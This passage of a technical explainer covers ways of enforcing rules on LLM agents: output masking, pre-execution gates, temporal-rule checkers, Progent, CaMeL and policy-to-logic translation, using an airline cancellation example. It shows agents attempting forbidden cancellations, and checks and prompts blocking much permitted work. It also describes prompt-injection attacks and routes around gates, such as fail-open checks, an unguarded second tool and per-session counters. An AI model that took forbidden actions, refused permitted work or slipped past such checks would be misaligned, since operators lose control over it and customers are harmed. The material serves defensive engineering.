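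With masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, but the mask then allows only zeros, so 00000 comes up with a probability of 1/2. The other 16 valid strings each keep their original probability of 1/32, which is about half what it would be if the software retried until it got a valid output.

Masking tokens that would break a grammar can change the meaning of the output, because the mask ensures only that some valid ending exists, not that it is a good one. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model would otherwise write "great" or "huge", but the grammar allows neither. The most likely word left is "real", which can only continue as "real disaster", even though the grammar also allowed "major success", which had the right meaning.

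Retrying avoids this distortion but can be slow. In the airline example, a valid output appears in 8% of attempts, so the software would need 12.5 attempts on average. Özgü and colleagues trained a small program that uses the state of the parser and lexer to estimate how likely the model, continuing on its own, is to reach a valid ending after each allowed token. Adjusting the probabilities with these estimates made the divergence from the ideal distribution four to five times smaller than with masking alone, and generation took at most 1.25 times as long. Tuccio and colleagues retrained the model to suit the grammar, which raised scores by an average of 9.8 points on three tasks.

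### Drafting freely before writing JSON

A simpler remedy is to let the model reason before the mask applies. In the method of Reddy, Walker and colleagues, the model first writes a draft without constraints, then writes the final output with a mask and the draft in its input. Since the draft already contains the answer, the model assigns a much higher probability to the required format, and $\alpha$ rises.

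For example, a model was given the equation $3(2x-1)=81$ and a schema whose only field was the answer. With masking alone, it wrote 27, which is the value of $2x-1$. When it wrote a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14. On GSM8K, drafting first raised the share of answers that were both right and valid from 15.2% to 39.0% for a model with 1 billion parameters, and from 86.4% to 95.2% for one with 14 billion.

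Part of the improvement comes from writing more text. When both methods used the same total number of tokens, drafting still helped three models on MATH500, but only by 3 to 9 points. In tests with four models, the second step preserved correct drafts 73% to 84% of the time and almost never repaired wrong ones. With a 7-billion-parameter model, drafting took about 13% longer than masking alone.

The model can also reason and answer in one pass, with the mask switched on only for the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that masking the answer this way improved GSM8K scores for all nine models they tested, including Qwen3.5-9B, which rose from 90.4% to 93.9%. Reddy, Walker and colleagues found that masking the answer lowered one small reasoning model's MATH500 score from 63.2% to 51.2%, but their comparison gave credit for unformatted answers, which may account for some of the difference. The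 evidence for letting the model reason freely before the mask applies is still good, since Lee and colleagues also found that separating the reasoning from the masked answer recovered most of the lost accuracy.

### Restricting the values as well as the format

Nguyen and colleagues distinguish format constraints, which fix only the output's structure, from validity constraints, which also limit its values. In one task, models join the last letters of four names. A format constraint allows any text as the answer, while a validity constraint allows only four letters. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". With the validity constraint, it answered "oyaa". Validity constraints raised accuracy by up to 17.4 points, while format constraints often changed nothing because the model already used the right format.

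A tighter constraint can also make answers worse. When Reddy, Walker and colleagues required the GSM8K answer to be an integer instead of allowing any text, one model's score fell from 81.6% to 63.0%. Geng and colleagues suggest how this might happen. If the constraint blocks the comma after "89", a model that would have written "89,000" might continue with "0000", giving 890,000, a valid integer that is ten times too large.

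### A valid decision about the wrong booking

For the airline, the mask guarantees that every finished decision names one of the three actions and a reservation number in the right format. This eliminates malformed calls, which were the least harmful failure, but the content can still be wrong. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) describes the same gap between valid format and correct content, which varies with model size.

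A mask can even hide a mistake. If the customer has not given a reservation number, an unmasked model might write "unknown" and get an error. A masked model has to write six letters or digits, and the number it invents could belong to someone else's booking. The schema should therefore include an action that needs no number, such as "ask", so that the model does not have to invent one.

The schema must also let the model refuse. If it allowed only "cancel", the mask would block the `I` at the start of the model's apology, and the model would write "cancel" every time.

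Validity constraints can also be specific to each customer. For each conversation, the airline's software can build a schema that permits only the logged-in customer's reservation numbers. The agent then cannot select another passenger's booking, as long as the login is genuine.

A mask can also make the model choose one of ten approved texts for any message about refunds, so no filter is needed to block its own wording. But its choice might be less accurate than an answer in its own words. When Nguyen and colleagues asked four models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative" but allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing", accuracy fell by 6 to 9 points. The prompt did not mention the substitutes, so listing the approved texts in the prompt might reduce the loss.

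None of these constraints determines whether the booking qualifies for cancellation, because the booking date is not part of the text. Masks can depend on more than the format, and a research system called Agent-C uses them to enforce the order of an agent's actions. The airline's software could look up the booking and remove "cancel" from the permitted actions when the policy forbids cancellation. The protection would then come from the record check, because the mask would only enforce its result.

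## Checking actions before they run

A record check does not need a mask to enforce its result. A gate can make the same check between the model's finished tool call and the tool, and it works with any model, including a rented one. It takes the proposed call and the current state of the system and returns one of two verdicts:

$$g(\text{tool}, \text{arguments}, \text{state}) \in \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

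If the verdict is "allow", the tool runs. If it is "reject", the software skips the tool and sends the model the reason. This kind of gate doesn't use a language model or change any data, so the same tool call in the same state always gets the same verdict.

Security engineers have long used the term reference monitor for a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use a protected resource. It has to meet three conditions:

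- Every action passes through it.
- The program it restricts cannot alter it or switch it off.
- It is small enough for people to verify completely.

A policy in a system prompt fails the last condition because nobody can verify how a model with billions of parameters will respond to it in every conversation. A gate is easier to verify because it can be short enough to fit on one page.

### The cancellation gate

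The airline's gate could look like this, with the first verdict ending the check:

```
gate(call, session, database, now):
  if call.tool is not "cancel_reservation": allow
  booking = database.find(call.reservation_id)
  if booking.owner is not session.customer: reject "not this customer's booking"
  if the customer has flown any part: reject "transfer to a human"
  if now - booking.created <= 24 hours: allow
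  if the airline cancelled the flight: allow
  if booking.cabin is "business": allow
  if booking.insured and call.reason is "health" or "weather": allow
  reject "no condition for cancelling holds"
```

Suppose a customer asks to cancel their own business-class booking, made three weeks ago, and has not flown any part of it. The booking is too old for the 24-hour condition and the airline has not cancelled the flight, but the gate allows the call because the cabin is business class, and the tool cancels the booking.

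Suppose the customer who claims to have booked this morning has an economy booking without insurance. The agent accepts the claim and writes a well-formed cancellation call. The gate finds that the booking was made 13 days ago and that none of the other conditions holds, so it rejects the call and the database stays the same. The customer's claim about the date doesn't affect the gate's decision because the gate never reads the conversation. The only fact it takes from the customer is the reason for cancelling, which the airline would have to add to the tool call as an argument.

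Seven yes-or-no facts determine the verdict on any cancellation, so a tester can run the gate on all 128 combinations and compare each verdict with the policy.

### Four gates on the airline tasks

In July 2026, Reddy and colleagues published the most direct test of such gates on the airline tasks. Of their four gates, one checked whether a booking qualified for cancellation, one checked baggage changes, one blocked any change to the number of passengers, and one blocked changes to records the agent had not read in that session. They ran all 50 tasks five times with the gates and five times without, then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task.

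| | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini, 250 runs each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini, repeat with 750 runs each | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| gpt-4o-mini, tasks right on all five runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| gpt-5.2, 250 runs each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Since 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures had been silent, the gates had many failures to catch. When a gate blocks a forbidden call, the block signals the mistake to the agent, which can still finish the task correctly, for example by explaining the refusal. On the task with the lying customer, the agents with gates succeeded in all 16 attempts.

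The improvement came mainly from the 26 tasks in which a gate blocked something, where success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The result is less certain for gpt-5.2 than for gpt-4o-mini, because its 95% confidence interval is a gain of 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has replicated it. Although gpt-5.2 is a much stronger model, it still attempted forbidden changes, and the gates blocked calls in 43 of its 250 runs.

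The gates differed greatly in accuracy. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the actions annotated as correct for the task. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 blocks (5%) were.

Reddy and colleagues attribute almost all of the gain to the cancellation gate. In a set of five candidate gates, removing it lowered the success rate by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6. But the overall gain was 12 points, so this comparison doesn't fully explain where the gain came from. Some of it may have come from the rejection messages, which tell the agent what it did wrong. They did not test whether a prompt that stressed the same rules would have helped as much. They also tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for, although the rules came from the policy.

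Gates helped little where the tools already enforced their own rules. In τ²-bench's retail tasks, the cancellation tool itself refuses forbidden requests. Success on eight of these tasks fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with gates, but the difference is within the range of chance, and much of it is explained by a bug that blocked corrected calls. On BFCL, a general test of tool calling, a gate blocked nothing in 200 tasks. An airline that controls its booking software could therefore build the eligibility check into `cancel_reservation` instead of adding a separate gate.

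### Rules about order

The policy also requires the agent to identify the customer and get an explicit yes before it cancels. The booking record doesn't show whether the agent has done either, so the gate has to keep track of earlier actions. For "verify identity before cancelling", an automaton with two states is enough:

| Current state | Identity check succeeds | Agent proposes a cancellation | Anything else |
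|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified (start) | Move to Verified | Reject | Stay |
| Verified | Stay | Allow | Stay |

Under this rule, an agent could still verify one customer and then cancel another's booking. The gate must therefore also record which customer the agent verified and check that the booking belongs to that customer.

Agent-C, the system from December 2025 in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, lets developers write such rules in a small language. Its "Before" rule can require that, before any cancellation of booking $r$, an earlier identity check must have returned the owner of $r$. An "After" rule requires a later action, such as a refund following every cancellation. Agent-C checks the rules while the model is generating a tool call:

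1. The model writes the name of a tool and its arguments.
2. Agent-C looks up the facts the rules need, such as who owns the booking.
3. It adds the proposed call to the record of the session and translates the record $\tau$ and the rules $\Psi$ into logical formulas.
4. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks $\tau \wedge \Psi$.
5. If they can, the call goes ahead. If not, Agent-C deletes the call and has the model generate another.

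Suppose the agent proposes a cancellation as its first action. The "Before" rule requires an earlier identity check, but the record contains none, so the conditions contradict each other and Agent-C rejects the call. The "After" rule causes no contradiction yet, because the refund could still follow. Agent-C checks this rule again when the model tries to end the session, and marks the session as an error if the refund is missing. Agent-C cannot force the agent to issue the refund, which is the limit Schneider proved for liveness rules.

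Deleting only the faulty call requires access to the model's token probabilities, so with a rented model Agent-C has to send the whole input again. Both methods enforced every rule on the airline tasks with the small model Qwen3-8B, but resending produced 899 output tokens per run, compared with 415 for deleting and continuing.

The paper proves that if the session has followed the rules so far, any call Agent-C approves will keep it compliant. The proof assumes that no other process changes the data in the meantime. The table shows results on ordinary airline tasks. The safe success rate is the share of tasks the agent completed correctly without breaking a rule.

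| Model | Obeyed the rules: alone | Obeyed the rules: with Agent-C | Safe success: alone | Safe success: with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.3% | 100% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The 100% follows from the proof if the formal rules match the policy, so the safe success rates are more informative. The weakest model gained the most, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain is small enough to be chance. In 17 further retail tasks, a simulated customer pursued a forbidden goal, such as diverting a refund. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the harmful goal in 29% of these runs without Agent-C and in none with it. However, the checks increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

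### Separating the agent's duties from its surroundings

An agent that follows its rules can still cancel a booking it shouldn't if the booking system returns wrong or incomplete data. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) handles this with contracts. Each contract has an assumption $A$ about what the agent's surroundings must provide and a guarantee $G$ about what the agent must do if they provide it. A session satisfies the contract when $A \rightarrow G$ is true.

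An airline's contract might assume that every booking record has an owner and a date, and guarantee that the agent cancels only the verified customer's bookings. If a record arrives without a date, the software reports a failed assumption and can withhold the record from the agent. The airline should then repair its database. If the agent tries to cancel another customer's booking, the software blocks the call and reports a broken guarantee, and the airline should look at the agent.

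The software checks each part of the contract one event at a time, as an automaton would. It blocks an action only if no later events could satisfy the contract once the action is taken. Xiao and colleagues describe a rule that requires approval before a refund and limits the amount to $42. The software blocks a $50 refund even after approval, because nothing that happens later could undo the violation. A rule that requires a confirmation after each refund, however, can still be satisfied until the session ends.

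They tested the system in September 2026 on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with explicit procedures, using Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No procedures given | 91% | 32% | – |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| A second model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| Contracts | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

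The prompt and the second model prevented most violations but also stopped a lot of permitted work. With a weaker model, the share of forbidden tasks the prompt blocked fell from 94% to 45%, while the contracts still blocked 98%. With the prompt, 87% of permitted tasks were completed when procedures had one or two rules, but only 18% when they had ten or more. With contracts, the rate never fell below 77%.

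Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, which develops the software the system is based on, so an independent test would be valuable.

### Restricting rules, tools, data and surroundings

Other systems also enforce limits outside the model, but they make different things impossible.

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is a language for writing rules that check an agent's actions before they run. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. For example, one rule is triggered by a money transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so asks the user to confirm. The transfer cannot go ahead until the user does. Other rules stop the agent, carry out a preset action, or have the model re-examine its plan, though this re-examination is only as reliable as the model.

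Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec rules for a simulated household robot on ten kinds of hazard, such as pouring water onto a laptop. With the rules, the robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues had written the rules for those hazards, so the result does not show how the rules would handle new ones. In the Agent-C experiments, Qwen3-32B with AgentSpec rules obeyed the airline policy in only 79% of runs because the rules failed to enforce the restrictions on cancellations. Its safe success rate was 38.7%, though, slightly higher than with Agent-C.

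Progent restricts which tools an agent can use and with which arguments. As Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, explain, the software blocks every call that no rule allows. A customer who asks about baggage would get an agent that cannot cancel anything. A language model writes the list of allowed calls from the user's request and may propose changes as the work proceeds. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a solver checks whether the new policy $P'$ satisfies

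$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

If a change only removes permissions, the software applies it at once. Any other change needs approval, so the agent cannot gain permissions unnoticed.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a tool returns, such as an email. Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. To simulate a careless user, the test software approved every request for more permissions. The low rate therefore reflects how well the model wrote the permissions, not the guarantee that they cannot grow without approval. Even when a user checks each request, Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted calls, such as one that persuades a shopping agent to prefer a certain product.

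CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, tracks where data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other reads untrusted text but has no tools, and can only return values such as an email address. Ordinary software runs the plan and labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these labels.

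Hidden instructions in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan. They can still change a value, for example by replacing Bob's address with the attacker's. But the label shows the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo while completing a similar share of tasks.

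CaMeL and Progent both treat the user's request as trusted. They could stop instructions hidden in a note on a booking, but not a customer who lies about the booking date, because that customer is the user. For that case, the airline still needs the cancellation gate.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that contains only the files, programs and network connections the operator has chosen. Unless the isolation has a flaw, an agent inside it can't reach anything else. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) lists sandboxes among the defences that work outside the model. If the airline's agent runs in a sandbox whose only connection leads to the gate, it has no other route to the booking database, which helps to meet the first condition for a reference monitor. But a sandbox alone would not stop a forbidden cancellation, because it doesn't examine what passes through the permitted connection.

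### Checking a workflow before deployment

Some developers define an agent's possible steps in advance as a graph whose arrows show which step can follow which. Software can then check every path through the graph before the agent goes into use. The tool Agentproof (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) reads such graphs from four common programming frameworks.

To check that a person approves every sensitive action, Agentproof removes the approval steps from the graph and searches for a path from the start to the sensitive tool. Any path it finds bypasses approval, and Agentproof shows it to the developer. For rules about order, Agentproof follows the graph and the rule's automaton together. A graph with 12 steps and an automaton with two states have at most 24 combinations to examine.

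Xavier and colleagues tested Agentproof on 18 workflows they had built themselves, including some with known faults. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way out, and ten had no human approval step. These figures don't measure how common such faults are in real systems. Ten random runs of one workflow never took a path that was missing a review, but Agentproof found it. It checked graphs of 5,000 steps in about a tenth of a second.

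A check before deployment can cover paths that testing never reaches, but it cannot use facts that exist only later, such as the date on a customer's booking. It also counts every arrow in the graph as a step the agent could take, so it may warn about a path that the agent could never follow. If the airline's agent can call any tool at any time, the graph contains every order of actions, including cancelling before verification. Agentproof could then only report the problem, and the airline would have to set a fixed order of steps or add a gate.

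Agentproof can also misread the graph. In LangGraph, one of the four frameworks, it recognizes an approval step by the word "human" in its name, so it would miss one called "manager approval". If the workflow changes while the agent is running, the earlier result no longer applies.

Nikolaou and colleagues' system checks each plan after the request arrives but before any tool runs. In one example from computer security, a plan would disconnect a computer without the required approval. The software finds the path that breaks the rule and sends it back to the planning model, which can add the missing step. This avoids running most of a plan before a gate stops it. CaMeL's own checks still run during execution, because some facts are not available earlier.

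### Testing the guarantee

The airline's gate is meant to guarantee that no booking is cancelled against the written conditions, whatever the model or the customer writes. The guarantee holds if every route to a cancellation passes through the gate, the gate always returns a verdict, its rule matches the policy, and the facts it uses are correct when the cancellation happens. Each of these assumptions can fail in practice.

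The gates that Reddy and colleagues built fail open, meaning they let a call through when its check crashes. If database lookups time out on a busy day, such a gate could let many forbidden cancellations through at once. Anyone who can make the check crash can disable it, which violates the second condition for a reference monitor. For tools that change data, the airline should treat an error as a rejection and pass the case to a person.

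The result of a check can also become out of date before the action runs. If the customer boards the first flight just after the check reads the record, the tool may cancel a trip that has already begun. Databases can prevent this by running the check and the change as one transaction, so no other process can alter the record in between.

A second tool can let the agent bypass the gate. For example, the airline might add `update_reservation`, which can set any field of a booking, including its status. The first line of the gate allows every tool except `cancel_reservation`, so the agent could cancel any booking through the new tool, even though the gate still checks `cancel_reservation` calls correctly. The airline can prevent this by blocking new tools until someone has written rules for them, as Progent does. It can also put the check in the database function that changes a booking's status,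 since every tool has to use that function.

Actions that are each permitted can also cause harm in combination. Suppose customers may pay to change their cabin. A customer with an economy booking could upgrade to business class and then cancel for a full refund, including the cost of the upgrade. The gate would allow the cancellation because the booking is now in business class. To prevent this, the gate would have to use the cabin from the original booking or keep a record of the upgrade.

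Xiao and colleagues built four examples in which each call was legitimate by itself and only the order, history or number of calls broke a rule. One was a third transfer when the limit was two. Their contracts caught all four violations, which a gate that checked each call separately missed. But a contract covers only the sequences its author thought of. The contracts' counters also cover only one session, so a customer could evade a limit by starting a new conversation unless the airline keeps the total in its database.

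Some harm involves no forbidden action. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks from AgentDojo against their contracts. Of the attacks that the contracts missed, 82% involved no harmful tool call. Some of these, for example, only changed the agent's written answer. In the rest of the missed attacks, the attacker got the agent to make a call whose arguments were all legitimate values.

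## Turning a written policy into a rule a program can check

A gate enforces the rule in its code, which may differ from the policy that people wrote, so it can run exactly as coded and still be wrong. Suppose a customer in Tokyo books at 09:00 and the airline stores that local time, but the gate treats it as Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is nine hours behind Tokyo. The booking then looks nine hours newer than it is, so the gate allows cancellation for 33 hours instead of 24. The same mistake gives the wrong period to every customer whose local time differs from UTC. For a customer in New York in winter, it shortens the period to 19 hours.

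### Translating one clause

Part of the airline's policy lets customers cancel if they have not flown any part of the trip and either booked within the last 24 hours or have a business-class booking. With $\neg$ for "not", $\wedge$ for "and" and $\vee$ for "or", this becomes

$$\text{may cancel} = \neg\,\text{flown} \wedge \left(t_{\text{now}} - t_{\text{booked}} \le 24\text{ h} \;\vee\; \text{cabin} = \text{business}\right)$$

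The formula looks precise, but the policy does not define its terms, so the programmer has to choose.

| Term | Possible definitions | A customer for whom the choice matters |
|---|---|---|
| $t_{\text{booked}}$ | When the customer first paid, or last changed the booking | Booked last week and changed the date this morning |
| $t_{\text{now}}$ | When the customer asks, or when the tool runs | Asks five minutes before the deadline and confirms ten minutes later |
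| cabin | The fare originally bought, or the current cabin | Bought economy and paid for an upgrade |
| flown | The first flight has left, or the customer was on it | Missed the first flight |

With two definitions for each of the four terms, the clause has $2^4 = 16$ translations that fit its wording. Running the gate on all 128 combinations of its seven facts would not reveal a wrong definition, because that test takes the facts as given. It checks how the gate combines "flown" with the other facts, but not how the software decides whether someone has flown.

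Real policies have the same gaps. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon Web Services report translating Ryanair's refund policy into logic. The policy offers a possible refund when a departure is at least five hours late, but it doesn't make clear whether people who took the late flight also qualify. It is also unclear how the policy treats a death on the day of travel rather than before it. A translator can notice these gaps, but only the airline can decide what it meant.

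### Clauses that need judgement

A program can check the booking time and the cabin directly because they are data, but it takes judgement to decide whether "my doctor says I can't fly" is a health reason or "sure, I guess" is an explicit yes. The airline can avoid some of these judgements by redesigning the conversation, for example with a confirmation button and a menu of reasons.

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of the safety and security requirements in three agent benchmarks. Most needed only a check on a tool's arguments, a fixed format, or a built-in confirmation or reply.

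Other clauses are hard to turn into a rule a program can check. *interwhen* (2026) gives the examples "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction". If an airline's policy promises a refund after a "reasonable" delay, no field in the database records whether a delay was reasonable. The airline can replace "a reasonable delay" with "a delay of at least five hours", which a program can check, but this changes the policy. A customer whose flight is delayed by four hours and fifty minutes would then get no refund, even if the delay made them miss a wedding.

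The alternative is to keep the judgement but make it as narrow as possible. In *SCOPE*, Mazza and Levi (2026) turn a policy into a Python program that sends specific questions to small language models and combines their answers. For the insurance condition, such a program could look up whether the customer is insured and then use a model only to check whether the message gives illness or weather as the reason.

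To find mistakes in the program, other models write examples on which it is likely to depart from the policy. A stronger model labels each example by applying the full policy, and the system revises the questions or the code. On four policy tasks, these programs had the highest average accuracy of the methods tested, and their verdicts changed much less between runs than those of large reasoning models. But the method does not provide formal guarantees. If the stronger model misinterprets a clause, revisions based on its labels will build the same error into the program.

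### How well language models translate

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) cites a widely repeated figure that 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations are correct. The figure suggests that models are bad at this kind of translation, but it comes from a test of planning problems rather than policies. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) first published it in July 2024.

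The models in that test translated descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description gives a starting situation, a goal and the possible actions, and a program called a planner looks for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Zuo and colleagues converted each translation and its correct answer into graphs, added every fact that the goal implied, and checked whether the graphs matched.

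The lower figure, 24.8%, is for OpenAI's GPT-4o without any training on the task, and the higher one is for Google's Gemma 2 27B after training on it. Of GPT-4o's translations, 96.1% were well formed and 94.4% described a problem that a planner could solve. So in about 70% of cases, a planner would have found a valid solution to the wrong problem.

Many errors apparently occurred because models used a version of the task from their training instead of the one in the prompt. A model translating an airline's policy could similarly fill a gap with a rule from other airlines.

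Both models are now more than two years old, and later results vary with the method and the test:

- *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) still found that most models struggled to produce fully correct PDDL.
- A 2024 method reached nearly 100% on another set of planning tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, according to the survey by Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025), in *LLMs as Planning Modelers*. It had the model write an intermediate description, refined that, and passed it to a logical reasoner.
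- *NeuroSTAR* (2026) translated rules about the order of events and got 96.4% and 100% right on two strict test sets.

The last result is closest to what the airline needs, but the researchers removed 48% of the benchmark data before testing because it was ambiguous or inconsistent. An airline can't discard the ambiguous parts of its policy. When the researchers turned to driving laws, the main obstacle was that the formal language lacked terms for what the laws describe.

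Some requirements cannot be expressed in a given formal language. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) therefore tests models on 90 everyday goals, 45 of which PDDL cannot express. For such a goal, a translator should report the problem instead of writing a similar rule with a different meaning.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, translated an actual policy, although a language model had drafted it. The policy has 88 rules for an agent that works with medical records, and earlier researchers had hand-coded checks for 23 of them. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rules in Cedar, a language for permissions. A program checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, a second model compared the Cedar rules with the original policy, and Gemini revised them.

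Mondl and colleagues then replayed recorded runs through the rules, which blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This shows that the rules have broad coverage, but not that they are correct, since a rule set that blocked every change would score 100%. Many of the blocked runs were ordinary tasks, and two of the rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and to get confirmation before any change. The researchers did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do.

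### Amazon's automated reasoning checks

AWS sells a service that translates both a policy and a chatbot's answer into logic, then tests one against the other. An and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Software splits the policy document into passages. A language model turns each passage into variables, such as "the passenger travelled", and rules that connect them.
2. The software merges variables that mean the same thing. The result is a set of rules $M$, which people can review and correct.
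3. When the chatbot answers a customer, language models translate the exchange into premises $P$, the facts it assumes, and a conclusion $C$.
4. A solver checks whether $M$, $P$ and "not $C$" can all be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows from the rules and the premises.

The solver also tests the opposite conclusion, which leads to three main verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Example under the airline's policy |
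|---|---|---|
| Valid | $C$ must be true | "You booked two hours ago and haven't flown, so you can cancel." |
| Invalid | $C$ must be false | "You have flown the first leg, but I can still cancel." |
| Satisfiable | $C$ may be true or false | "You have insurance, so you can cancel." |

The third answer is only satisfiable because it leaves out the reason for cancelling and whether the customer has flown.

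A solver is most useful where rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a chatbot tells a senior that $35.40 isn't enough for a park ticket. The ticket costs $35.75 with the normal senior discount, but the park also sells credit below face value. Using credit reduces the discount, but a visitor who buys $15 of credit for $9 still pays only about $35.34 in total. The solver found this case, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both accepted the chatbot's answer.

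The solver does not check whether the premises are true. If the agent tells the lying customer "You booked this morning and haven't flown, so you can cancel", the verdict is "valid", because the conclusion follows from the premises. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* warns of a similar case, in which a student hands in homework late with a fake doctor's note. The service may find this valid if the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine. The service also only reports its verdicts, so the operator's own software has to withhold a bad answer.

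### What the 99% measures

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the 99%. A reader could easily conclude that the service recognizes 99 out of 100 correct answers. In the published research, the figure above 99% is for what An and colleagues call soundness:

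$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{wrong answers approved}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - \frac{10}{1{,}689} = 99.4\%$$

They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, using rules that no person had reviewed. Across these 1,689 tests, the service approved 179 answers, of which 169 (94.4%) were correct. But it approved only 14.9% of the 1,131 correct answers. Its overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, was 42.4%.

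Because a checker that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%, An and colleagues also report the share of correct answers approved. They argue that a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection in regulated businesses, where a person can handle the rejected answers. A simpler method, which approved an answer only if a language model judged it correct all three times, approved 366 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. An airline that could accept a few more mistakes might prefer this method, especially since the AWS checks take 5 to 15 seconds per answer.

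Both sets of figures come from wrong answers that the researchers made by altering correct ones, for example by deleting a condition. Mistakes that chatbots make on their own may be easier or harder to catch.

### Finding bad rules before customers do

A solver can generate test cases by picking values that the rules allow and presenting them as a scenario, such as "a business-class customer who missed the first flight may cancel". Someone who knows the policy then judges whether the scenario is right. This tests the rules without relying on a model to translate the case. To test the translation of answers as well, operators can use questions and answers in ordinary language. AWS announced in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) that its service can also generate these.

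Contradictions are another sign of a bad rule. The Ryanair policy begins with a general statement that customers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and it lists exceptions much later. The first translation missed the connection and produced two separate rules:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

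If the airline turns a passenger away from a flight and the flight then leaves, the passenger meets both conditions. The rules cannot both hold in that case, so the service reported the case as impossible and named the two rules.

Translating the same text several times can reveal ambiguity. The AWS service has three models translate each answer, and by default it gives a verdict only if all three translations support the same claim. This reduced wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut the share of correct answers approved from 28.0% to 14.9%. When translations differ, the solver can produce a case that fits one but not the other. For two definitions of "flown", that case would be the customer who missed the first flight, and the airline could settle the definition by deciding how to treat that customer.

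*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) instead translates a text into logic and back again, then repairs only the step that went wrong. Neither method detects a mistake that every translation shares. If all three models wrongly translate "flown" as meaning that the flight has left, their translations will match despite the error.

People therefore still have to review the rules, and the way the rules are presented affects how accurately they do it. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied rules about who may access data in the cloud and found that language models explained them fluently but not precisely enough to rely on. The researchers built a tool that computes which requests a rule allows and summarizes those requests in readable form. On the hardest part of the task, people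 reviewing a change to the rules were right 93% of the time with these summaries and 39% without them. The AWS service avoids loose paraphrases by using fixed "if … then …" templates to display its rules in English.

Reviewing the rules for the Ryanair policy took several hours. On 62 test answers, the review raised the share of correct answers approved from 25.0% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none. The improvement is encouraging, but only 18 of the test answers were wrong, so approving none of them is consistent with a true wrong-approval rate of up to 15%. The reviewers had also already used some of the tests while correcting the rules.

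*interwhen* goes further by using Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to verify policy-checking code that a model has written. A proof can show that the code matches a formal statement of the policy, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what the airline meant.

### When the deciding fact is missing

Even a correct rule cannot help if the software applying it lacks the facts the rule depends on. Wu and Gong (2026) tested what agents do without those facts in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*. In one case, a user asks an agent to share a folder with a new engineer, David Liu. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet includes pay guidance that only managers and the personnel department may see, but nothing the agent can read reveals the restriction.

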